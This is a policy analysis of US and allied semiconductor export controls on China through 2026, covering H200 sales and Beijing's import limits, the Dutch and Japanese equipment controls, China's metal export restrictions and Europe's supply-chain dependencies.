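The US government acted against both channels in November 2026. A new rule closes the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American compute in overseas data centres, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026). The rule also requires licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List.

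The market reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. This suggests that Chinese customers were important to the business there. But only a few weeks after the rule, nobody can tell whether those customers have lost their computing power or will find it elsewhere.

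### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, with a presumption of refusal. Chang and colleagues expected this to add to the difficulties of China's AI industry. Washington later allowed sales again, but by then Beijing did not want the chips. In December 2025 Chang wrote for MERICS that the government had begun systematically telling companies to "use domestic", and was giving data centres energy subsidies to offset the higher power use of Chinese chips. She called the policy "a giant bet" that Chinese technology could compete and that AI development would not suffer.

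That same month President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The rule that followed on 13 January 2026 capped sales of each chip to China at half the number sold in the United States. The US government collected its share of the proceeds through a 25 percent tariff on chips passing through the United States for testing. CNAS calculated that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s, or nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents if a comparable AMD chip was included. It considered the safeguards almost unenforceable because nobody could stop a Chinese cloud company from renting the chips to the military.

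In January, Beijing approved orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for some 400,000 H200s, according to MERICS's March 2026 comment *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. In it, Chang called the decision a "reality check" for China's chip ambitions, because the leading AI companies still needed Nvidia. She put the H200 at more than six times the power of the H20. At six times, the approved chips would equal about 2.4 million H20s in peak arithmetic, but this comparison ignores networking and memory. The two chips are much closer in memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a trained model can answer.

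Few of the H200s had arrived by November. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). In November, a source told Reuters that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If "several" means five, the total is about 50,000 chips, equivalent to about 300,000 H20s, which is an eighth of what the January approval implied.

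American security reviews, which Chang mentions, caused some of the shortfall, but by November Beijing was the main obstacle. According to AsiaOne, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to ship more. She did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold 2.4 billion dollars' worth of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October. That is about 2 percent of the 107.6 billion dollars in data-centre revenue that Nvidia announced for the quarter.

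The sales figure and the stockpile are hard to reconcile. 2.4 billion dollars for 600,000 chips is 4,000 dollars each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Nvidia may have booked most of the sales in other quarters, or the unnamed sources may have overstated the stockpile. If the stockpile figure is roughly right, the chips in Hong Kong exceed CNAS's estimate of everything China would make in 2026.

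Chinese developers are short of chips, but by late 2026 Beijing was causing part of the shortage. US controls still kept out Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, while Chinese import policy kept out many H200s that Washington had approved for sale. Officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should give priority to Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). This makes technical sense because Chinese chips are weakest at training. Companies could also use some of the American chips abroad. Each buyer's US licence covered up to 100,000 H200s, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

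Chang's March prediction that Beijing would keep balancing cutting-edge AI against self-reliance has therefore held up, though Beijing favoured self-reliance more than the approval of 400,000 chips suggested. McGuire's view that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a ploy to get better chips has held up less well, because Beijing still blocked most of the better chips once they were offered.

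### The argument over tighter controls

There is less evidence that the controls caused Beijing's resolve than that the resolve exists. As with chipmaking machines, Beijing's ambitions are older than the controls. China published its first national AI strategy in 2017, five years before Washington restricted AI chips. Chang and colleagues make the safer claim that the controls "reinforced" Beijing's conviction. Analysts at CSIS argue that the controls also speed up localisation.

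Export controls on chips and on chipmaking equipment have different effects. Huawei and Cambricon gain customers when Washington withholds Nvidia's chips, but the companies that manufacture their chips struggle to meet that demand when it also withholds lithography machines. Export controls can therefore increase China's effort to become self-reliant while reducing what that effort produces.

CFR and CNAS both want to keep strong controls. CFR's McGuire warned that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. CNAS feared that chipmakers would use the H200 decision to press for sales of even better chips. Both warnings depended on China buying nearly everything that Washington allowed. CNAS noted that Beijing was sending mixed signals about imports, but by November the mainland had received far less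 than either forecast of the possible inflow.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American technology. But when Washington offered the H200 in 2026, Beijing limited imports and kept directing companies to Chinese suppliers, which counts against his claim that China could be kept dependent.

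Rhodium Group, a research firm, has tried to put numbers on the choice. It compares the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In one scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. In the other, his administration enforces the controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium's estimates of the American lead in 2030 also depend on how quickly China expands its own production:

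| US policy | Weak growth in Chinese production | Strong growth in Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production grows equally under either policy, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both columns. Huang's case is strongest if strict enforcement is the reason Chinese production becomes strong rather than weak. The United States would then have a fivefold lead in 2030 under either policy, and strict enforcement would have given up the revenue for nothing. But Beijing protected its chipmakers even when American chips were available, so their growth probably depends less on US sales policy than Huang suggests.

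The near-term effect is larger. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the American lead in 2027, from six times to twelve. If the ratio doubled only because Chinese firms lost compute, they would lose half of what they have, which roughly matches Grunewald's estimate of how much they smuggle or use remotely. Rhodium doubts that Washington will commit fully to either course, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

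According to Rhodium, the central disagreement is about how much a temporary lead is worth. The two sides differ over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe that fully automated AI research could be months away and that the United States must use its lead in compute before then. On that view, a twelvefold lead in 2027 matters more than whatever China's factories can produce in 2030. Huang and others expect AI to keep developing normally, which would give China's domestic industry time to matter. MERICS's four premises are compatible with either view, because none concerns how quickly an advantage in compute turns into a lasting advantage in AI.

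## Europe's choices on chip controls and supply risks

Europe has little say in how many AI chips Nvidia may sell to China, but it does have a say in sales of chipmaking machines. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines, so the US government has needed Dutch help since it first tried to keep these machines out of China in 2018.

*Export Controls and the US-China Tech War* (Barkin, 2020) argues that Europe needs its own export-control policy, citing SMIC's order for an EUV machine from ASML. Barkin, then a visiting fellow at MERICS, was giving his own views. The machine weighs 180 tons and costs about 150 million dollars. ASML needed a Dutch licence to deliver it under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Washington pressed the Dutch government to refuse, and SMIC did not get the machine. Prime Minister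 Mark Rutte agreed to the ban after White House officials shared a classified intelligence report in July 2019, according to *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* (van der Lugt and van der Putten, 2022).

Barkin expected Washington to make similar demands about other technologies and thought the EU was badly prepared. The EU could copy controls that Wassenaar members had agreed but could not add its own. Its negotiators had failed to reach a deal on cyber-surveillance technology after almost three and a half years, and that was only one of 14 categories on an American list of emerging technologies. Only a few member states made such goods, so most governments took little interest. Barkin warned that if each country bargained with Washington alone, the EU would split, and its companies could face American sanctions for sales that European law allowed. He wanted member states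 to give the European Commission a formal mandate to assess the risks of new technologies. He also wanted leaders to make the subject a priority and governments to handle trade and security together, as Japan was starting to do.

Barkin left open whether Europe should follow Washington or resist it. He expected Washington to find the Wassenaar Arrangement too slow and to press a few allies in Europe and Asia to act outside it, which is roughly what Washington did after October 2022.

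### Why Europe hesitated in 2022

The US rules of that month restricted American chipmaking machines as well as chips. *Why Europe Struggles With US Export Controls on China*, which Hmaidi and Arcesati published under their own names in The Diplomat two months later, explains why allies were reluctant to follow. They argued that the United States does not lead in every type of chipmaking machine, and that Tokyo Electron in Japan or ASMI in the Netherlands could start making what China needed within months. ASML also made most of the world's DUV machines, which SMIC had used to get below 10nm. Washington could have extended its Foreign Direct Product Rule to such machines, but that would have badly damaged trust, so it needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose controls themselves.

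European governments shared some of the American concern about China's military, but many did not see Beijing as a strategic rival or want to contain its technology in general. European companies also feared losing sales in China, which they said they needed to pay for research. ASML made 34 percent of its equipment sales there in early 2022. Hmaidi and Arcesati were a little sceptical of these concerns, because ASML had a waiting list of buyers elsewhere. ASMI had also told investors that the rules would affect 40 percent of its sales in China, but later data suggested 15 to 20 percent.

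The article describes two further worries. If Chinese companies could not make advanced chips, they might flood the market with subsidised mature-node chips, where European companies were strong. Beijing might also retaliate, for instance by withholding rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Hmaidi and Arcesati did not conclude that Europe should refuse to help. They wanted it to take China's military use of civilian AI seriously, and they expected Europe's "lack of resolve" to clash increasingly with Washington's impatience.

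### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The Dutch and Japanese governments moved faster than the article might suggest. According to *New US Export Controls* (Chorzempa and von Daniels 2023), a paper for the Berlin institute SWP, they reportedly agreed with Washington in January 2023 to adopt at least some similar controls. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023. The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September and covered ASML's more advanced DUV machines and some deposition equipment. In September 2024 the Dutch government added two older DUV models.

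By May 2024 Washington also wanted to stop ASML's staff from doing some kinds of maintenance on machines already in China, according to *Can the EU hold back the great tech decoupling?* (2024) from the Centre for European Reform (CER). Unlike a ban on sales, this would affect production lines that Chinese fabs are already running. The US government wanted controls on ASML's German suppliers, such as Zeiss and Trumpf, as well, so that China could not rebuild the company's supply chain. Germany resisted and also opposed letting Brussels decide on export controls, according to CER's *It's up to the EU to hold back the great tech decoupling*.

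*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study by economists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, measures how the American controls affected trade. It uses monthly export figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for 32 categories of chips, wafers and chipmaking machines. The study compares exports to China of the goods Washington restricted with exports of the same goods to other countries, and with exports of unrestricted chip goods to China. If the controls had no effect, all three should have moved in parallel.

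Exports of the restricted types of machine from countries other than the United States rose by 66 percent, or about 11.45 billion dollars a year. The EU's exports rose by 139 percent, Singapore's by 94 percent and Japan's by 65 percent, while Taiwan's fell by 38 percent. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of goods, the overall rise shrank to about 37 percent but remained clear. US chip exports to China fell by 22 percent on their preferred estimate, though this result is statistically weak. US machine exports did not change significantly.

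These numbers support the premise that Washington cannot control China's access to these machines on its own. They are weaker evidence that Chinese fabs replaced American machines with European ones, because American exports should then have fallen. Chinese fabs seem mostly to have bought more machines, probably in part to stockpile them before the allies tightened their own rules. The method also cannot fully rule out that Beijing's subsidies raised demand for the same machines at the same time.

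The largest increase followed the late-2023 update to the American export controls, when the Dutch and Japanese rules were already in force. The trade categories are too broad to show whether those rules failed, because they do not separate DUV machines that need a Dutch licence from older ones that do not. China may have bought large numbers of machines that the allies never meant to withhold.

### Who pays for the controls

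Van der Lugt and van der Putten made the sharpest objection to Dutch participation, arguing in a journal of the Dutch institute Clingendael that the controls would cost European firms much more than American ones. The October 2022 rules concentrated on lithography and deposition, where European firms are strong, and left out etching, where American firms lead. American firms had also found it easier to get export licences in the past. ASML sold 5.4 billion euros' worth of DUV machines in 2020, almost 4 billion of it from the advanced types. It used such revenue to develop the next generation of machines. Its only real competitor, Nikon of Japan, was already telling Chinese customers that its machines contained no American technology.

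The trade figures do not support this objection, at least up to August 2024. EU exports of machines to China grew about twice as fast as Japan's, while American suppliers lost market share. The American rules were also wider than the objection suggests. They barred US citizens from helping to develop certain advanced chips in China, and Chorzempa and von Daniels put the cost to American equipment makers in the billions. Even so, European firms may sell fewer machines later, because a fab that stockpiled them in 2023 will need fewer in the following years. The study's data end too early to show such a drop.

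Chorzempa and von Daniels drew almost the opposite lesson. They thought inaction would also hurt Europe, because Washington would tighten its rules anyway and Europe would lose the chance to influence them. They proposed that the EU adopt controls strong enough to persuade Washington to drop the Foreign Direct Product Rule for goods traded between them. European companies would then answer only to European authorities for those goods, though they might not be able to sell more to China than before. Washington had set a precedent in 2022, when it exempted its partners from the version of the rule it applied to Russia because they had imposed similar controls.

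The Clingendael article and the SWP paper disagree about how far to restrict China, but both call for a common European position, as Barkin had. The Dutch government has leverage because of ASML, but Washington and Beijing can easily pressure it if it negotiates alone. The obstacle is that member states would have to give up some control over national security, which Germany has resisted.

### China's own export controls

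Beijing's retaliation began in July 2023, when it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military equipment, would require licences. China makes around 90 percent of the world's supply of each. Arcesati, Chimits and Hmaidi (2024) found in *Keeping Value Chains at Home*, a MERICS report, that Chinese exports of the unprocessed metals to the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stopped completely after the controls took effect. Exports to other OECD countries recovered to slightly below their earlier level. The pattern strongly suggests retaliation, because the three countries that stopped receiving the metals were the ones that had restricted exports of chipmaking machines.

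The damage was limited, however. Beijing's 2023 lists covered 22 customs categories of gallium, germanium and graphite products, and export volumes hardly changed in most of them. Graphite exports fell sharply at first but were roughly back to normal by March 2024.

Arcesati and colleagues argue that Beijing uses export controls to keep production in China as well as to retaliate. It has banned exports of the technology for making rare-earth magnets but not of the magnets, so foreign companies can keep buying from Chinese factories but will find it harder to build their own. From 2020 to 2023 the Swedish battery company Northvolt could not get artificial graphite from China, while Chinese battery makers building plants in Hungary had no such trouble.

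According to their report, China might hesitate to use these powers because a cut-off encourages customers to find other suppliers. Officials dropped a plan to ban exports of some solar-panel technology after Chinese companies and experts pointed out that Western competitors were restarting production. China has also not restricted exports of silicon carbide, a chip material, although it accounts for 44 percent of world exports. Restricting finished wafers would drive foreign buyers away from an industry that Beijing is still trying to build.

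Beijing showed less restraint in 2025. It put controls on rare earths and some magnets in response to President Trump's tariffs, and in October it announced much wider controls that also covered the technology for processing rare earths. On 30 October, after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, China suspended the wider controls for a year. According to *Beijing hold'em*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, European companies benefited, but the EU had done little to bring the pause about, and licences remained hard to get. In *Trump-Xi trade truce gives Europe one last chance to finally de-risk*, Hmaidi warned that Europe had been lucky and could not count on the same luck again.

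Europe's need for Chinese metals could also weaken its controls on machines. In August 2025, the German Marshall Fund's newsletter *Watching China in Europe* reported that Beijing was expected to offer a steadier flow of rare earths in return for looser European technology controls. In *Avoiding a race to the bottom*, published that October, Arcesati advised the EU to reject such a trade and use its market power to win concessions instead. This is consistent with her view that China harms itself when it uses its leverage. But to follow her advice, governments would have to threaten to restrict China's access to the European market while their own factories may be short of magnets.

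### Europe's dependence on Chinese chips

Europe also buys chips from China, and sends its own there for packaging. Kleinhans and Lee (2021), in *China's rise in semiconductors and Europe*, the second report of the joint project with MERICS, advised the EU to look beyond subsidies for new fabs. They recommended three other uses of money and attention:

- Chip design: faster funding for start-ups, cheaper access to design software, and long-term investment in the open RISC-V architecture.
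- Packaging: new plants in Europe, and more capacity in partner countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.
- Monitoring: a permanent EU team that maps the supply chain, in place of one-off studies after each shortage.

Packaging was the most neglected of these. Europe had less than 5 percent of the world's packaging capacity in 2019, while Taiwan and China had more than 60 percent between them. Kleinhans and Lee pointed out that building a new fab in Europe does not remove the risk of sabotage if the fab ships its wafers to China for packaging.

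The Nexperia dispute of 2025 showed that the same arrangement can also cut off supply. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars and other products. It produces many of its wafers in Europe but packages most of its chips in China. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block management decisions at the company because it feared Nexperia would move technology and production out of Europe. Within days Beijing barred exports from the Chinese plant, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. Beijing relaxed the ban after the Trump–Xi meeting, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

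The chips were cheap and technically simple, but a carmaker can't deliver a car without them or quickly switch to chips it hasn't tested and approved. The episode supports the 2021 advice on packaging more strongly than any of the market shares in the report does.

The data show little clear sign of the flood of subsidised Chinese chips that Hmaidi and Arcesati feared in 2022. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that Chinese exports in the chip categories Washington had restricted fell by about 18 percent compared with related goods. They think China's own industries absorbed the extra output. The estimate does not rule out a flood later, because the categories mix advanced chips with mature ones, and European firms could still have lost customers inside China.

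Europe's dependence on Chinese chips may start with ordinary memory. American and South Korean manufacturers have been moving production to the more profitable memory for AI, which leaves the cheaper kinds to China. Hmaidi wrote in MERICS's *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot to AI* (June 2026) that China's CXMT had 5 percent of the world market for DRAM, a computer's working memory, in 2025. YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage, expects to more than double its capacity by 2027. Europe makes no memory chips, and the EU's subsidy programme, the Chips Act, concentrates on other types of chip. European companies may be tempted to switch whole product lines to Chinese memory because it is cheap and available. Hmaidi advises them to build up stocks and to keep Western memory chips in use and certified, so that they can switch back if Beijing stops deliveries.

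Keeping a second supplier certified is sensible and probably not very expensive. Stockpiling is harder to justify during a shortage, when prices are already high and extra orders raise them further. Hmaidi doesn't estimate the cost, and she says the industries she is advising are highly sensitive to price.

### What MERICS advises now

In the policy options that end their July 2025 report, Chang and colleagues advise Europe against copying China's attempt to build every layer of AI at home. Beijing accepts much waste in pursuit of strategic goals, and after years of funding it still struggles to produce competitive AI chips. Europe would do better to use its existing niches in the chip supply chain and its large stock of industrial data, which companies could use to train smaller, specialised models. Chang and colleagues think Europe's lack of data infrastructure probably needs the most urgent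 attention.

They also want Europe to decide deliberately whether to build Chinese AI into its own systems. Europeans had already begun to use DeepSeek without any such decision, although Chinese developers must obey the Communist Party's demands on censorship and national security. Europe faces a similar choice over hardware. If it relies on American chips, the US government could restrict the supply or threaten to. Huawei's chips perform worse, may be a security risk and might even put their users in breach of US export controls. Specialising in niches does not solve this problem, because Europe would still have to buy its AI chips from others.

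ASML, the obvious example of a niche, shows the limits of the advice. Its monopoly gives Europe leverage only if European governments decide how to use it, and so far they have mostly responded to American requests.

The advice to stick to niches is also hard to reconcile with other MERICS work. Kleinhans and Lee wanted Europe to invest in design and packaging, where it is weak, and Hmaidi wants an updated Chips Act to support a reliable supply of memory, which Europe doesn't make at all. Specialising makes Europe more competitive, while spending on weak areas protects it against a cut-off. The 2021 study left readers to weigh this trade-off, and MERICS has still not said how much competitiveness Europe should give up for that protection.

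Coordination is the most consistent part of the advice. In 2024 Arcesati and colleagues asked companies to tell governments, in confidence, how Chinese officials were handling their licence applications. They suggested stricter requirements to share this information within the EU, so that Beijing could not play member states off against each other, and exchanging warnings with partners such as the United States. They doubted that the exchange with the United States would survive if Trump returned to office. ECFR's *Trump in Beijing*, published in 2026, advises Europeans not to expect too much from working with Washington on China. That leaves coordination among EU members and with countries such as Japan and South Korea, with which Barkin had already recommended regular talks in 2020.

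MERICS does not think EU members are united. Its June 2026 report on European responses to Chinese technology is titled *Fragmented Europe*, and MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* page lists separate chapters on the EU, Germany, Ireland and Italy. The title of Arcesati's EU chapter, "Shepherded by Brussels, Europe awakens to Chinese technology", suggests that she sees the Commission as leading the response.

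Industry's main objection is cost. Jacob Gunter, who leads MERICS's work on the economy, told Euronews (2026) that cheap Chinese components had made European products more competitive. A company that pays more for another supplier bears that cost itself, while much of the benefit of a secure supply goes to its customers and the wider economy. Companies will therefore probably diversify less than governments would like unless they are paid or required to. Hmaidi proposes incentives. On 29 May 2026 the Commission said it planned to reduce Europe's exposure to China in areas such as raw materials while continuing to trade with it.
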